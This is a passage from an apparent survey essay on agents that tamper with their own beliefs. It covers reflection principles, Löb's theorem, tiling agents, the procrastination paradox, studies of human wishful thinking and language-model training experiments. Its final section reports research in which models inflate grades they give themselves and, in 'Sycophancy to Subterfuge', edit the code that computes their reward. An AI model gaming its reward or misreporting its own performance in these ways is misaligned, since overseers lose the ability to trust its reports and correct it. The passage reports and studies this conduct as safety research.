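Here *D* is the average amount by which *r* will exceed the credence that the later evidence supports, judged by the agent's present beliefs. Suppose the robot knows its credence will be 0.95 if the sensor reports "delivered" and 0.5 if it reports "not delivered". These reports support credences of only 0.6 and 0.4, so *D* is 0.35 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. Subtracting *D* restores the credences that the evidence supports. If a routine will write 0.99 whatever happens, *D* is 0.49 and the robot's corrected credence stays at 0.5.

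The robot may not know whether anything will tamper with its credence. Suppose that with probability *e* a routine sets its credence in success to 1 regardless of the facts, and that otherwise a perfect camera sets it to 1 if the robot has succeeded and 0 if it hasn't. If the robot starts with a credence of 0.5 and learns that it will later be certain of success, it should raise its credence to 1/(1 + *e*). That is 0.91 if the chance of tampering is 10%, and 0.67 if it is 50%.

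Briggs's formula follows from the probability calculus alone, so the agent needs a model of its own faults to find the value of *D*. If it expects to overrate its evidence as often as it underrates it, it can set *D* to zero and obey the reflection principle. It can't assume this if it chooses its edits because they are comforting, since its errors then all run in the same direction.

Van Fraassen originally defended the principle with a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent accepts one at a time and that together guarantee it a loss. Before the report, the robot considers 0.60 a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if the parcel is in the box and is valid only after a "delivered" report, so it sells the ticket to a bookmaker at that price. After a "delivered" report, the edited robot considers 0.95 fair and buys the ticket back, losing 0.35. By adding a side bet on the report itself, the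 bookmaker can guarantee a profit of 0.175 whichever report arrives.

The robot would lose this money because of its edit, not because it was wrong to distrust its later self. Briggs argues that the bets expose self-doubt, the suspicion that one's beliefs are or will be incoherent, and that even a perfectly coherent agent can have this suspicion. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) adds that the argument for reflection needs dubious assumptions about the agent's infallibility. Without them, an agent that updates by Bayes' rule but violates reflection faces no sure loss, while an agent with any other update rule still faces one.

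A foreseen change in an agent's standards of evidence is harder to deal with. Briggs imagines an agnostic who may enrol at a university where all the professors hold that belief is a matter of choice, and who expects to leave 90 per cent confident that God exists. If the teaching will help her recognise a kind of evidence she now misses, she should defer to her later self. If it will only damage her judgment, she shouldn't, and if she suspects some of each, she should defer in part. The robot whose engineer offers to correct its sensor setting has to make the same judgment using only its present standards.

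Van Fraassen (1995) observed that most of his critics' examples resemble the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens would drive him mad. He also offered a more general defence of reflection that doesn't depend on Dutch books. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, keeps reflection for learning and other favourable changes, and adds a backward-looking principle for forgetting and other unfavourable ones. With either approach, the agent still has to work out which kind of change it faces.

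### Why a formal system can't endorse all its own proofs

A result in logic prevents an agent that reasons by proof from replacing this estimate with a proof that its own reasoning is sound. A formal system has axioms and rules of inference, and a proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule. A program can check such a list. A system that contains basic arithmetic can also describe its own proofs by coding them as numbers, so it can express "there is a proof that the parcel is in the box".

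To trust itself completely, the system would have to accept "if X is provable, then X" for every sentence X. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, is that a system of this strength can prove "if X is provable, then X" only when it can prove X. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) restates the theorem.

To see why, let X be "the parcel is in the box", and suppose the robot's axioms include "if I can prove X, then X". Logicians know how to construct a sentence, L, that amounts to "if L is provable, then X". The robot can then reason as follows:

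1. Suppose L has a proof. The robot could check that proof, so it could also prove that L is provable.
2. L itself is "if L is provable, then X". Putting this together with step 1 gives a proof of X.
3. By the axiom about its own proofs, X is true.
4. So if L is provable, then X. But that is what L amounts to, so the robot has just proved L.
5. L is therefore provable, and X follows.

The robot has proved that the parcel is in the box without consulting the sensor. The same argument works for any statement X, so a system that endorsed all its own proofs could also prove that the parcel is jammed, or that 1 equals 2. A robot that wanted to believe it had succeeded would need only one modest-looking axiom, that its proofs about parcels are reliable, to become certain of success through valid reasoning.

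*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several logics of knowledge and belief widely used in game theory, computer science and philosophy become inconsistent in this way once an agent can form self-referring sentences. It proposes two weaker logics that avoid the problem.

The theorem matters when an agent wants to approve a successor. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that build or become new agents much like themselves, with similar goals. Such an agent usually can't check its successor's actions in advance, particularly if the successor is cleverer. Arbital's online encyclopedia entry *Vingean reflection* compares this to the chess computer Deep Blue. People couldn't predict its exact moves, but they understood its search method well enough to be confident that it was trying to win.

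Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that an action serves its goal, and its successor will follow the same rule with the same axioms. The agent knows only that the successor will have proved any action it takes to be good. To approve the successor, the agent must infer from this that the action will be good, but that means endorsing proofs in its own system, and Löb's theorem blocks this inference.

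The agent can still approve a successor that uses a weaker system, if the agent's own axioms are strong enough to prove that system sound. But that successor can approve only a successor with a still weaker system. An agent that starts with ten such levels can hand over control only ten times. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests avoiding the problem by letting the second agent prove theorems but not act. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean preventing it from changing some of its code.

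### The procrastination paradox

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed that an endless chain of trust is possible by constructing an infinite series of systems, each of which proves that the next is sound, meaning that everything the next one proves is true. None of these systems contradicts itself, but they do prove false things, and the procrastination paradox shows how.

An agent runs forever and rewrites itself every night, so each day has its own version. There is a button, and every version succeeds if it or any later version presses it. Nothing is lost by waiting. Each version follows the rule "if I can prove that a later version will press the button, I leave it alone; otherwise I press it". Today's version reasons like this:

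1. Tomorrow's version will either press the button or leave it alone.
2. It will leave the button alone only if it has proved that some later version will press it.
3. Tomorrow's proofs are sound, so in that case a later version will press it.
4. Either way, somebody presses the button after today, so I can leave it alone.

Tomorrow's version of the agent reasons the same way, and so does every later version, so none of them ever presses the button even though each is certain that it will be pressed.

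Every version bases its certainty on the next version's certainty, and since there is no last version, nothing ever supports it. This isn't belief tampering, since no version changed a credence or a rule because it liked the result. Switching to probabilities doesn't automatically help. If every version assigns probability 1 to a later press, their credences agree with one another, and no single day without a press refutes them.

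Yudkowsky reports a general result by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong, which he calls the Procrastination Theorem. In any infinite series of systems that extend ordinary arithmetic, if each proves the next one sound, then none of them is true of the ordinary numbers. They are true only of structures with extra "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and all the rest. In the button case, the day of the promised press would be one of these extra numbers, so the button would never be pressed.

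A more modest kind of trust can continue forever without error. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* constructs an endless series of sound systems, each of which proves only that the next is consistent, meaning that it will never contradict itself. That is enough to trust some of a successor's conclusions. If a consistent system proves that the button will never be pressed, it is right, because a press would be a checkable event that contradicted the proof. But a proof that the button will eventually be pressed may be wrong, since no finite number of days without a press contradicts "eventually". Unfortunately, an agent's belief that its goal will eventually be met has the same weakness.

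The paradox assumes infinitely many days, which no real agent has. If the last day is known, the agent's final version can't prove that anyone will press the button later, so it presses the button itself. A penalty for delay also helps. If pressing the button loses a tenth of its value each day, an agent that compares values will press it at once. The paradox is therefore more a test of rules for self-trust than a forecast about machines. People see immediately that somebody has to press the button, and a rule that doesn't account for this can't be a complete account of good reasoning. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), agents that trust their future selves because they trust their own reasoning are inconsistent, while agents that trust them without a reason are usually consistent but untrustworthy.

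### Trust without proof

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies agents that weigh probabilities instead of looking for proofs. Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show that a probabilistic agent would trust itself. In the paper, one decision-maker trusts another with respect to a particular set of possible modifications if it would not prefer to make any of them when given the chance. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them.

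Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. An updateless agent responds to each observation in the way that has the highest expected utility under its original prior. For example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth (0.5 × 100) − (0.5 × 10) = $45. An agent that updates on seeing heads will refuse to pay, so before the toss it has a reason to modify itself into one that will pay. An updateless agent doesn't need this modification because it would pay anyway.

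The paper proves three main theorems, each concluding that the agent does not strictly prefer to modify itself. Theorem 1 is about UDT 1.1, a version of the theory in which the agent chooses its responses to all possible observations in a single calculation. The theorem assumes that only the agent's outward behaviour affects its expected utility. Any plan that involves self-modification then has an equally good alternative in which the agent only pretends to make the change and later acts as the modified agent would have. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because, with everything settled in one calculation, no part of the agent has to trust another.

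UDT 1.0 chooses each response separately, so whether it should trust its future reasoning is a real question, but it can also fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button, has its memory of the choice erased, and then presses again. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice is green with probability *g*, it expects 10*g* dollars from green and 5(1 − *g*) from red, so it will press red whenever *g* is below one third. Theorem 2 covers UDT 1.0 by assuming that the agent never fails to coordinate in this way, an assumption Demski and colleagues call unjustifiable.

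Theorem 3 does better by assuming more about how the agent reasons. It limits each self-modification to forcing one later response, and the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Forcing a response is worth the same as leaving oneself alone and knowing that one will respond that way anyway.
2. No forced response can be worth more than the best available response.
3. The agent expects whatever its later self picks to be worth at least as much as the best response.
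4. The agent knows that its later self will pick by the same decision rule, so it loses nothing by leaving that self alone.

The agent doesn't need to know which response its later self will pick. The argument relies heavily on step 3, which Demski and colleagues admit is a strong assumption, comparable to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. (The full argument also assumes that the two choices don't conflict.) They add that the agent might satisfy step 3 by overestimating how good its future decisions will be. An overconfident agent can therefore meet the theorem's conditions and trust itself without deserving that trust.

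The theorems cover few edits to beliefs. Every modification in the paper changes what the agent does after some observation but leaves the prior the same. The parcel robot's edit to its trust parameter fits because its only effect is to make the robot drive on after "not delivered". The robot rates this as a loss by its prior, so it declines the edit. In a robot with many sensors and jobs, the same kind of edit would change many responses at once, which Theorem 3 doesn't allow. An edit to the prior would change the standard by which an updateless agent rates everything. None of the theorems deals with such an edit, and none requires the prior to be accurate.

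Demski and colleagues describe their results as mathematical sketches. They regard the prior as a serious difficulty, because an agent with limited time to think starts out with almost arbitrary beliefs, and committing to whatever seems best under those beliefs is questionable. They offer only conjectures for fixing this. They also expect that any realistic theorem about learning agents will still need some limit on self-modification, since an agent can't learn whether a permanent change was good if it never sees all the consequences.

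### Beliefs that help to make themselves true

The fairness assumptions in these theorems exclude environments that react to what an agent believes. Suppose a customer can read the robot's credence that the parcel will go into the box before the robot tips it out, and she comes out to hold the box open only if that credence is above 0.5. Nine in ten parcels go in with her help, and one in ten without it. A credence of either 0.1 or 0.9 would then be perfectly accurate.

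Mennen's *When wishful thinking works*, which credits the idea to Scott Garrabrant, describes such cases with a function *f* that maps an agent's credence to the true chance that results from holding it. A credence *c* is accurate if it is a fixed point of *f*, meaning that *f*(*c*) = *c*. When there are several fixed points, Mennen advises adopting the one with the highest expected utility. For example, a patient who knows that a placebo will work if he believes in it may as well believe in it. Demski's *FixDT* turns this into a decision theory in which the agent's credences must be a fixed point and the agent must choose the best fixed point available.

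Choosing 0.9 over 0.1 is not deception, because the robot's believed value and true value are both 0.9, and anyone who opened the boxes would find the robot well calibrated. The choice isn't belief tampering either, because it sacrifices no accuracy. It also passes current-belief evaluation, as long as the robot already knows how the customer behaves.

Both essays extend this idea to ordinary action. If a robot's motor turns on whenever the robot believes strongly enough that it will, then "the motor will run" and "the motor will stay off" are each accurate once believed, and the robot acts by choosing which to believe. If such a robot always needed prior evidence before believing that its motor would run, it might never move.

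Now suppose that the customer helps more as the robot's credence *c* increases, so that the chance of success is 0.2 + 0.6*c*. The only accurate credence is 0.5, the solution to *c* = 0.2 + 0.6*c*. If the robot instead makes itself certain of success, the true chance rises from 0.5 to 0.8, so more parcels arrive even though the robot is overconfident by 0.2.

Mennen argues that an agent can't really choose such a belief. If it adopts certainty because it calculates that the chance will be 0.8, then its actual credence is 0.8, and the chance that goes with that credence is only 0.68. Repeating the step gives 0.61, then 0.56, and eventually settles at 0.5. The credence of a robot that kept learning from its results would fall in much the same way. But this argument applies to an agent that still has access to its calculation. An agent that can write to its own memory could make itself certain,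 though it would also have to delete the calculation and stop itself from updating.

The false certainty also affects the robot's other decisions. Suppose the robot has no sensor and uses the same credence to decide whether to make a second delivery. If a second delivery is worth 0.6, the accurate robot makes it and gets 0.6, while the certain robot drives on and gets 0.8. If a second delivery is worth 0.9, the accurate robot gets 0.9, while the certain robot drives on and still gets 0.8.

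These cases make a ban on optimistic edits harder to word. The table compares three possible rules for a robot. The robot's starting credence is 0.1 when the customer's help depends on a threshold and 0.5 when the help increases smoothly.

| Rule for edits | Help above a threshold | Help that increases smoothly |
|---|---|---|
| Never raise a credence without new evidence | Stays at 0.1, true chance 0.1 | Stays at 0.5, true chance 0.5 |
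| Raise it only if it will be accurate afterwards | Moves to 0.9, true chance 0.9 | Stays at 0.5, true chance 0.5 |
| Raise it if present beliefs predict a higher true chance | Moves anywhere above 0.5, true chance 0.9 | Moves to 1, true chance 0.8 |

A ban on every rise in confidence without new evidence is too broad, since it leaves the threshold robot failing nine times in ten with no gain in accuracy. Current-belief evaluation, the bottom rule, rejects beliefs that are merely comforting but accepts false beliefs that do some good. Requiring accuracy afterwards loses 0.3 of true value in the smooth case, but this may be worthwhile because anyone can test for accuracy by opening boxes. Under the bottom rule, robots with harmful delusions and robots with useful ones would both be overconfident, and an inspector would have to know *f* to tell them apart.

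The robot also has to know *f*, which is difficult to learn. If it holds a credence of 0.1 and sees one parcel in ten arrive, it can't tell whether more confidence would bring the customer out or whether the chute is bad. *FixDT* argues that an agent can probably learn only the fixed points that attract, where a credence slightly away from the point produces a chance closer to it. Both 0.1 and 0.9 attract in the threshold case, but an agent that has settled at one may never get evidence about the other. A reviewer of *FixDT* sketches how an agent restricted to attracting points could learn which of two systems it controls, and sees little wrong with the restriction, but Demski worries that the attracting points may be terrible and the others wonderful.

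His example is a news network whose forecasts of bank runs help cause them. Each week there are about 5 per cent more runs than the network predicted, so its honest reporters keep raising their forecasts and the runs keep increasing. The executives tell them to report 10 per cent less than they believe. This might calm depositors for a while, but the reported figures are no longer probabilities, and viewers who notice can add the 10 per cent back. The parcel robot's customer could make a similar correction. Once she learns that the outcomes the robot is certain of happen four times in five, she may read a displayed 1 as 0.8 and help accordingly, which would lower the chance of success to 0.68.

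## Models of and experiments on people who choose comforting beliefs

The robot whose customer reads its credence gains from false certainty because the customer responds to it. A person can gain more directly, because hopeful beliefs are pleasant to hold. Economists use the term anticipatory utility for the enjoyment or dread a person feels now about an outcome she expects later. *Wishful Thinking* (Caplin and Leahy, 2019) traces the idea to the economist William Stanley Jevons, who thought people care about the future only because their expectations affect how they feel in the present. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which people dreaded an electric shock enough to pay to shorten the wait for it.

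Someone with anticipatory utility is much like an agent with a belief-based reward, since part of her utility depends on her own credence. People are also the only kind of agent in which researchers have measured the effect of desire on belief.

### Why a little optimism pays

Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, ask which beliefs would give a person the happiest life. Her happiness at any moment is the expected utility she calculates with her own credences, which may be wrong. Her well-being is the average of this happiness over her life, weighted by the true probabilities of events. If she spends one period looking forward to a result and the next living with it, then

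well-being = ½ × (expected utility by her beliefs + expected utility by the true probabilities)

For the parcel robot, this would be the average of the believed value and the true value. Both terms depend on what the person does. She acts on the same beliefs she enjoys, so she can't look forward to being rich tomorrow while saving as if she will be poor. Her beliefs are set once, at the start, and she then updates them by Bayes' rule. They must be coherent and assign zero probability to impossible events, so she can be convinced that her lottery number will win only if she holds a ticket.

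A simplified example shows why some optimism is beneficial. A student has an even chance of passing an exam and must decide how much to save in case she fails. Each extra 0.1 of credence in passing gives her 0.1 of pleasure. If she overestimates her chance by *b*, she also saves too little, which lowers her welfare by 2*b*².

| Credence in passing | Pleasure gained | Loss from saving too little | Net gain |
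|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.045 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The pleasure is first-order, meaning it grows in proportion to the overestimate. The loss is second-order, growing with the square of the overestimate, so it is tiny when the overestimate is small. This is because a student with accurate beliefs saves the best possible amount, and saving slightly more or less than that changes the result very little, just as a small step from the top of a rounded hill hardly changes one's height.

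Brunnermeier and Parker prove a similar result for an investor who divides her money between a safe asset and a risky one. Believing that a good return is slightly more likely, and a bad one slightly less likely, immediately raises the utility she anticipates, while the resulting change in her portfolio barely lowers her actual expected utility. If the risky asset has a positive expected excess return, she will therefore either buy more of it than an investor with accurate beliefs would or bet against it. She may even buy an asset that loses money on average, provided it offers a small chance of a large gain, like a lottery ticket.

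The parcel robot can only go back or drive on, so its true value does not change smoothly with its prior. Suppose its prior is set to maximise the average of its believed and true values. With the earlier figures (an even chance of delivery and a second delivery worth 0.48), an accurate prior makes both values 0.54. With a prior of 1, the robot ignores every report and drives on. It believes it gets 1 and actually gets 0.50, for an average of 0.75, so certainty does much better than accuracy. If a second delivery were worth 0.9, an accurate prior would make both values 0.9, while certainty would still average 0.75, so the robot would be better off with an accurate prior. Brunnermeier and Parker similarly conclude that beliefs should stray furthest from the truth where mistakes do little harm.

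Brunnermeier and Parker regard the choice of beliefs as hard-wired and unconscious. The person doesn't do this calculation herself, because if she knew the true probabilities it uses, she could hardly go on believing something else. They also assume that she can't work out the truth from her own beliefs.

### Beliefs chosen at a cost

Caplin and Leahy object that this divides the person in two, since she is objective when choosing beliefs and optimistic when choosing actions. In their model she uses her chosen beliefs throughout, and what holds her back is a direct cost of departing from the evidence. Let *p* be the probability that the evidence gives to an outcome, *q* the probability she chooses to believe, and *u* the outcome's utility. She picks the values of *q* that maximise

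Σ *q* × *u* − *c* × Σ *q* × ln(*q*/*p*)

The first sum is her expected utility. The second, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how easily experience would distinguish her beliefs from those the evidence supports. The number *c* is the price of departing from the evidence. (Caplin and Leahy write it as 1/θ.)

At the best choice, she can't gain by moving a little probability from one outcome to another. Adding a little to an outcome changes the total at a rate of *u* − *c*(ln(*q*/*p*) + 1), so this quantity must be the same for every outcome. It follows that ln(*q*/*p*) equals *u*/*c* plus a constant, or

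*q* is proportional to *p* × exp(*u*/*c*)

Suppose the evidence gives success a probability of 0.3, and success is worth 1 and failure 0. If *c* is 1, success gets a weight of 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82 and failure keeps its weight of 0.7. Dividing 0.82 by the total weight, 1.52, gives a believed probability of success of 0.54. If *c* is 0.5, the weight for success is 0.3 × 7.39 = 2.22, and the believed probability rises to 0.76.

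The wish therefore multiplies the believed odds of success, just as a favourable report would. At a cost of 1, it has the same effect as a report of "delivered" from a sensor that is right 73 per cent of the time. The wish cannot make an outcome seem possible if the evidence rules it out, and it can only slightly raise the believed probability of an outcome that is already nearly certain. The distortion is largest when success is somewhat less likely than failure.

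Caplin and Leahy use the model to explain procrastination. A task costs 1 if done today. If the person waits, she is equally likely to be free tomorrow, when the task will cost 0.5, or busy, in which case she will have to do it later at a cost of 2. Waiting costs 1.25 on average, so she should do the task today. With *c* at 1, however, she convinces herself that she has an 82 per cent chance of being free, which makes waiting appear to cost only 0.77. Adding the cost of distorting her beliefs brings the total to 0.99, still just less than the cost of doing the task today, so she waits.

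This calculation leaves out the harm that false beliefs may do later. The person in Caplin and Leahy's model evaluates her choice much as an agent using future-belief evaluation would, except that the evidence limits how optimistic she can become. Raising the utility of success makes her more optimistic, even if optimism will lead her to make a harmful mistake. In the model in *Optimal Expectations*, the prospect of that mistake would limit her optimism.

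Caplin and Leahy also describe a version in which the person chooses how to interpret each new signal instead of choosing her final belief. In a self-modifying agent, this corresponds to editing a trust parameter. She exaggerates how strongly the signal supports the conclusion she wants, then combines it with her prior using Bayes' rule, so her reasoning seems sound to her. Two people with opposing views can therefore see the same evidence and disagree even more.

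Choices alone can't show that someone is thinking wishfully, because an agent with accurate beliefs and a suitably altered utility function would make the same choices. Caplin and Leahy therefore suggest testing for the difference by collecting data on beliefs as well as choices.

### Acting for the sake of good news

*Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (Quattrone and Tversky, 1984) tested whether people choose actions that are signs of a good outcome even when the actions don't cause it. In the experiment, 38 undergraduates held a forearm in circulating cold water before and after exercise. Some believed that tolerating the cold for longer after exercise was a sign of a healthy heart, while others believed the reverse. Students tended to change their tolerance in the direction they believed was a sign of a healthy heart, and most denied trying to.

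Keeping an arm in cold water for longer doesn't improve the heart. If a student does it deliberately, it also stops being evidence about the heart, much as the language model's own guess about the prize was no evidence of where the prize was. But a student trying to impress the experimenter would also have held out for longer, so the change in tolerance doesn't by itself show what anyone believed.

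*Self-deception requires vagueness* (Sloman, 2010) describes a kind of self-deception in which people deliberately change their behavior, then treat it as evidence about themselves. In four experiments, participants were told that speed indicated either above-average or below-average intelligence, and tracked a dot on a screen as fast as they could. They deceived themselves only when the feedback on their speed used vague terms instead of exact values. Exact feedback presumably left them less room to see a deliberate change in speed as their natural speed.

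Theorists disagree about what happens in the mind when people deceive themselves. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010) write in *Self-deception as self-signalling* that some regard self-deception as only judgement biased by motive, while others think part of the self actively manipulates information, as one person does when deceiving another. Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, questions the comparison with deceiving another person and names Quattrone and Tversky among those who rely on it. Both biased judgement and active manipulation of information could count as belief tampering.

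### Patterns that may bring a shock

The best evidence that people believe what they want to believe comes from Engelmann and colleagues, who ran five experiments with 1,714 participants. In each trial of the first experiment, a striped patch tilted to the left or right flashed on a screen, and the participant could earn money by identifying the tilt. If the patch had tilted in one of the two directions, the participant had a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock within the next eight seconds. Her answer didn't change the chance of a shock, so she did best by reporting what she saw.

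A participant who wants to feel safe will lean toward seeing the safe pattern, so she will be right more often when the safe pattern appears and less often when the dangerous one does. Engelmann and colleagues measured wishful thinking as this difference in accuracy. They varied which tilt was dangerous so that a habit of answering "left" couldn't produce a difference. Later experiments took place online and replaced the shock with a loss of money.

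| Experiment | Participants | Task | Possible bad outcome | Accuracy gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Tilt of one patch | Electric shock | 4.1 |
| 2 | 221 | Tilt of one patch | Losing £0.10 or £5 | 16.5 |
| 3 | 426 | Overall tilt of eight patches | Losing £1 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 407 | Majority colour of 100 dots | Losing £1 | 8.5 |
| 5, loss group | 300 | Tilt of one patch | Losing £0.50 | about 14 |
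| 5, gain group | 300 | Tilt of one patch | Not gaining £0.50 | about −5 |

Across the first four experiments, participants identified 78.1 per cent of safe patterns and 69.8 per cent of dangerous ones. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the threat removed almost a third of their advantage over guessing. A repeat of the first experiment with 50 people reproduced the main effect.

The first experiment also measured beliefs directly, with payments that rewarded participants for stating their real confidence. Dangerous patterns appeared half the time, but participants' average credence that they had seen one was 48.6 per cent. This small but statistically significant gap violates conservation of expected evidence. An agent that chose its evidence selectively but updated on it correctly would not show this gap.

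In all four experiments, the bias was larger when the pattern was harder to identify, which fits Sloman's finding about vague feedback. In the shock experiment, the bias was statistically significant only for the hardest patterns, where it reached about 8 points.

The results on monetary incentives are harder to reconcile with the economic models. If people weigh the comfort of a belief against the money it loses them, they should become less biased as the reward for accuracy rises. Engelmann and colleagues raised the reward by factors of up to 200. Participants took longer to answer and reported concentrating harder, but in the first three experiments their bias did not fall. The formula in *Wishful Thinking* implies that the distortion should grow with the amount at stake, but raising the possible loss from £0.10 to £5 made participants more anxious and increased their bias by only 2.7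 points, which was not statistically significant.

In the fourth experiment, participants had up to 40 seconds to look at the dots and could count them. The higher reward reduced the bias among the 38 per cent who said they sometimes counted. The 9 per cent who always counted had no significant bias under either reward. This suggests that money reduces the bias when it leads people to gather better evidence. However, participants chose how often to count, and the reward made no significant difference to the bias in the whole sample. Engelmann and colleagues propose that people can deceive themselves freely, but only up to a limit set by the evidence.

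### Null results and pessimism

Before these experiments, laboratory evidence for wishful thinking was weak. A 2007 meta-analysis by Krizan and Windschitl found evidence of it in people's predictions, but not in their confidence or stated probabilities. As Engelmann and colleagues recount, Mayraz reported wishful thinking in unpublished work in 2011, but Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez failed to replicate it in 2022 and found pessimism instead. Coutts found the effect in one of three tasks, and Barron found no tendency to give more weight to good news about winning a prize.

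Mijović-Prelec and Prelec paid participants to predict a pattern before seeing it and to identify it afterwards. The later answers leaned toward the predictions, but the same lean appeared in a control condition in which participants had little reason to be wishful. The participants may simply have been sticking to their first answer, a form of confirmation bias.

Most of the earlier studies offered people gains, and the fifth experiment in the table suggests that this matters. It offered two groups the same possible earnings, but described them to one group as losses from £16 and to the other as gains from nothing. The group facing losses was wishful, while the group hoping for gains was slightly pessimistic. Some of the pessimists may have been hedging, since correctly reporting "no gain" gave them a chance of an accuracy payment to offset the missed gain. Even so, the experiments give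 much stronger evidence that dread affects beliefs than that hope does, whereas the economic models treat the two alike, as differences in expected utility.

### How far the comparison with machines goes

The trade-off applies to any agent that is rewarded for its credence and also acts on it. If the reward varies smoothly with credence and the agent's actions are close to the best available, a small overestimate will raise its reward more than it harms its results. Training could select for optimistic beliefs in a system that never considers whether to adopt them, much like the unconscious process in Brunnermeier and Parker's model. A machine might follow that model more closely than people do, because a planner or a training algorithm can respond to small changes in reward that had no detectable effect on the participants' bias.

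People also have only limited access to their own beliefs. They can't directly overwrite a credence, so they have to rely on doubtful evidence, selective attention or convenient forgetting. Clear evidence was the most reliable restraint on the people in these experiments. A participant who has counted 54 blue dots and 46 red ones has little room for a comforting mistake. But clear evidence might not restrain a robot at all if it can write to its own memory, because it could store a 0.99 probability of success even after a perfect camera had shown it a jammed parcel. In Caplin and Leahy's formula, such a robot has a very low *c*, the penalty for departing from the evidence. If *c* is 0.1, a probability of 0.3 becomes 0.9999.

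Machines, however, need not share the human motive for choosing comforting beliefs. The human bias appears to depend on anxiety, which people have for reasons unrelated to any designer's objective. Brunnermeier and Parker suggest that evolution need not have eliminated optimism, because many environments favour risk-takers and happiness is linked to better health. A parcel robot feels no dread while it waits for a report, and it has anticipatory utility only if its objective rewards the belief itself. Brunnermeier and Parker show that accurate beliefs are optimal in their model if well-being counts only the final outcome.

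## Experiments on language models that grade themselves or train on their own confidence

Some researchers have deliberately given language models an objective that rewards the belief that a goal has been achieved. A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. In reinforcement learning, the model answers questions, each answer receives a reward, and a training program adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, to make highly rewarded answers more likely. The reward usually comes from outside the model, for example from a program that checks maths answers against the correct ones, but in these experiments it is either a grade that the model writes or a measure of how sure the model is.

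### Models that write their own grades

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) begins with a short proof, similar to the one about the hedonistic agent that resets its utility function to 1. It shows that if an agent can always give itself the maximum reward, and can't earn as much by doing its task, its best policy is to give itself that reward at every step. However, the agent may not learn this policy in training.

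To see whether it would, Africa and Ting trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks. The models had to judge whether a film review was positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, or summarise a news article in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples, under one of three conditions:

- In the control condition, the model only did the task, and its reward was an external score.
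- In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its answer, but the reward was still the external score.
- In the self-grade condition, the grade was the reward.

On summaries, Llama's reward in the self-grade condition rose to about 0.95 while its external score stayed near 0.05, compared with an external score of about 0.20 in the control condition. Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as the average grade minus the average external score. For summaries, inflation was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 when it wasn't. For film reviews, it was about 0.20 in the self-grade condition. In the honest condition, it was near zero or negative for both reviews and arithmetic. Taking the grade out of the reward therefore removed the inflation on tasks with clearly right or wrong answers, but less than half of it for summaries.

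The 0.55 figure is hard to interpret because the external score for summaries was ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. A good summary in different words gets a low score, so a model that graded it 0.7 would count as inflating its grade. The difference between 0.92 and 0.55 is better evidence, since both conditions used the same scale and the same request for a grade.

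Africa and Ting suggest that inflation was worst for summaries because the task is ambiguous. Low scores on the task could also explain it. If a model always awards itself 1, its inflation equals 1 minus its actual score, so inflation is highest on the task with the lowest scores. Separating the two explanations would require a task that is hard but has clear answers.

Mistral inflated its grades but still learned the task, reaching about 0.75 on arithmetic, whereas Llama mostly abandoned the tasks. Accuracy increases the self-grade reward only while the grades depend on it. Once a model gives every answer top marks, right and wrong answers get the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour either outcome.

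Africa and Ting acknowledge that they tested only two small models on three tasks and that writing a high grade is a very simple kind of manipulation. Larger models might resist it or manipulate their grades more subtly. They add that a model aware of its situation might inflate its grades even when the grades don't affect its reward, for instance to influence whether people deploy it.

Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported a rarer and more elaborate case in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained language models on a series of tasks that rewarded cheating, beginning with flattery of a user's political views, and then gave the models a task in which they could edit the code that computed their reward. The models edited it in a small fraction of attempts, although no earlier task had trained them to do so. Retraining the models not to cheat on the early tasks reduced the tampering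 but did not eliminate it.

Neither experiment shows that a model came to believe it had done well. A grade is a statement, and training can raise it directly, just as a chess robot can increment its win register. Africa and Ting did not measure the model's confidence in a second way, such as by testing whether it would choose to redo a summary it had just graded as perfect.

### Rewarding a model for being sure

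Other researchers compute the reward from the model's own probabilities or from repeated answers, so the model can't raise it just by writing a bigger number. This is close to a belief-based reward. The attraction is practical: correct answers are expensive to collect, and for some questions nobody knows them, whereas a model's confidence is always available and tends to be higher when the model is right. Three measures are common:

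- Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. Two equally likely tokens have an entropy of 0.69, a split of 90 to 10 has 0.33, and certainty has 0. The reward rises as the average entropy over an answer falls.
- Self-certainty is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between a uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely, and the model's own distribution for the next token. It rises as the model's probabilities become less even.
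- In majority voting, the training program samples several answers to one question. It gives a reward of 1 to every answer that matches the most common one, and 0 to the rest.

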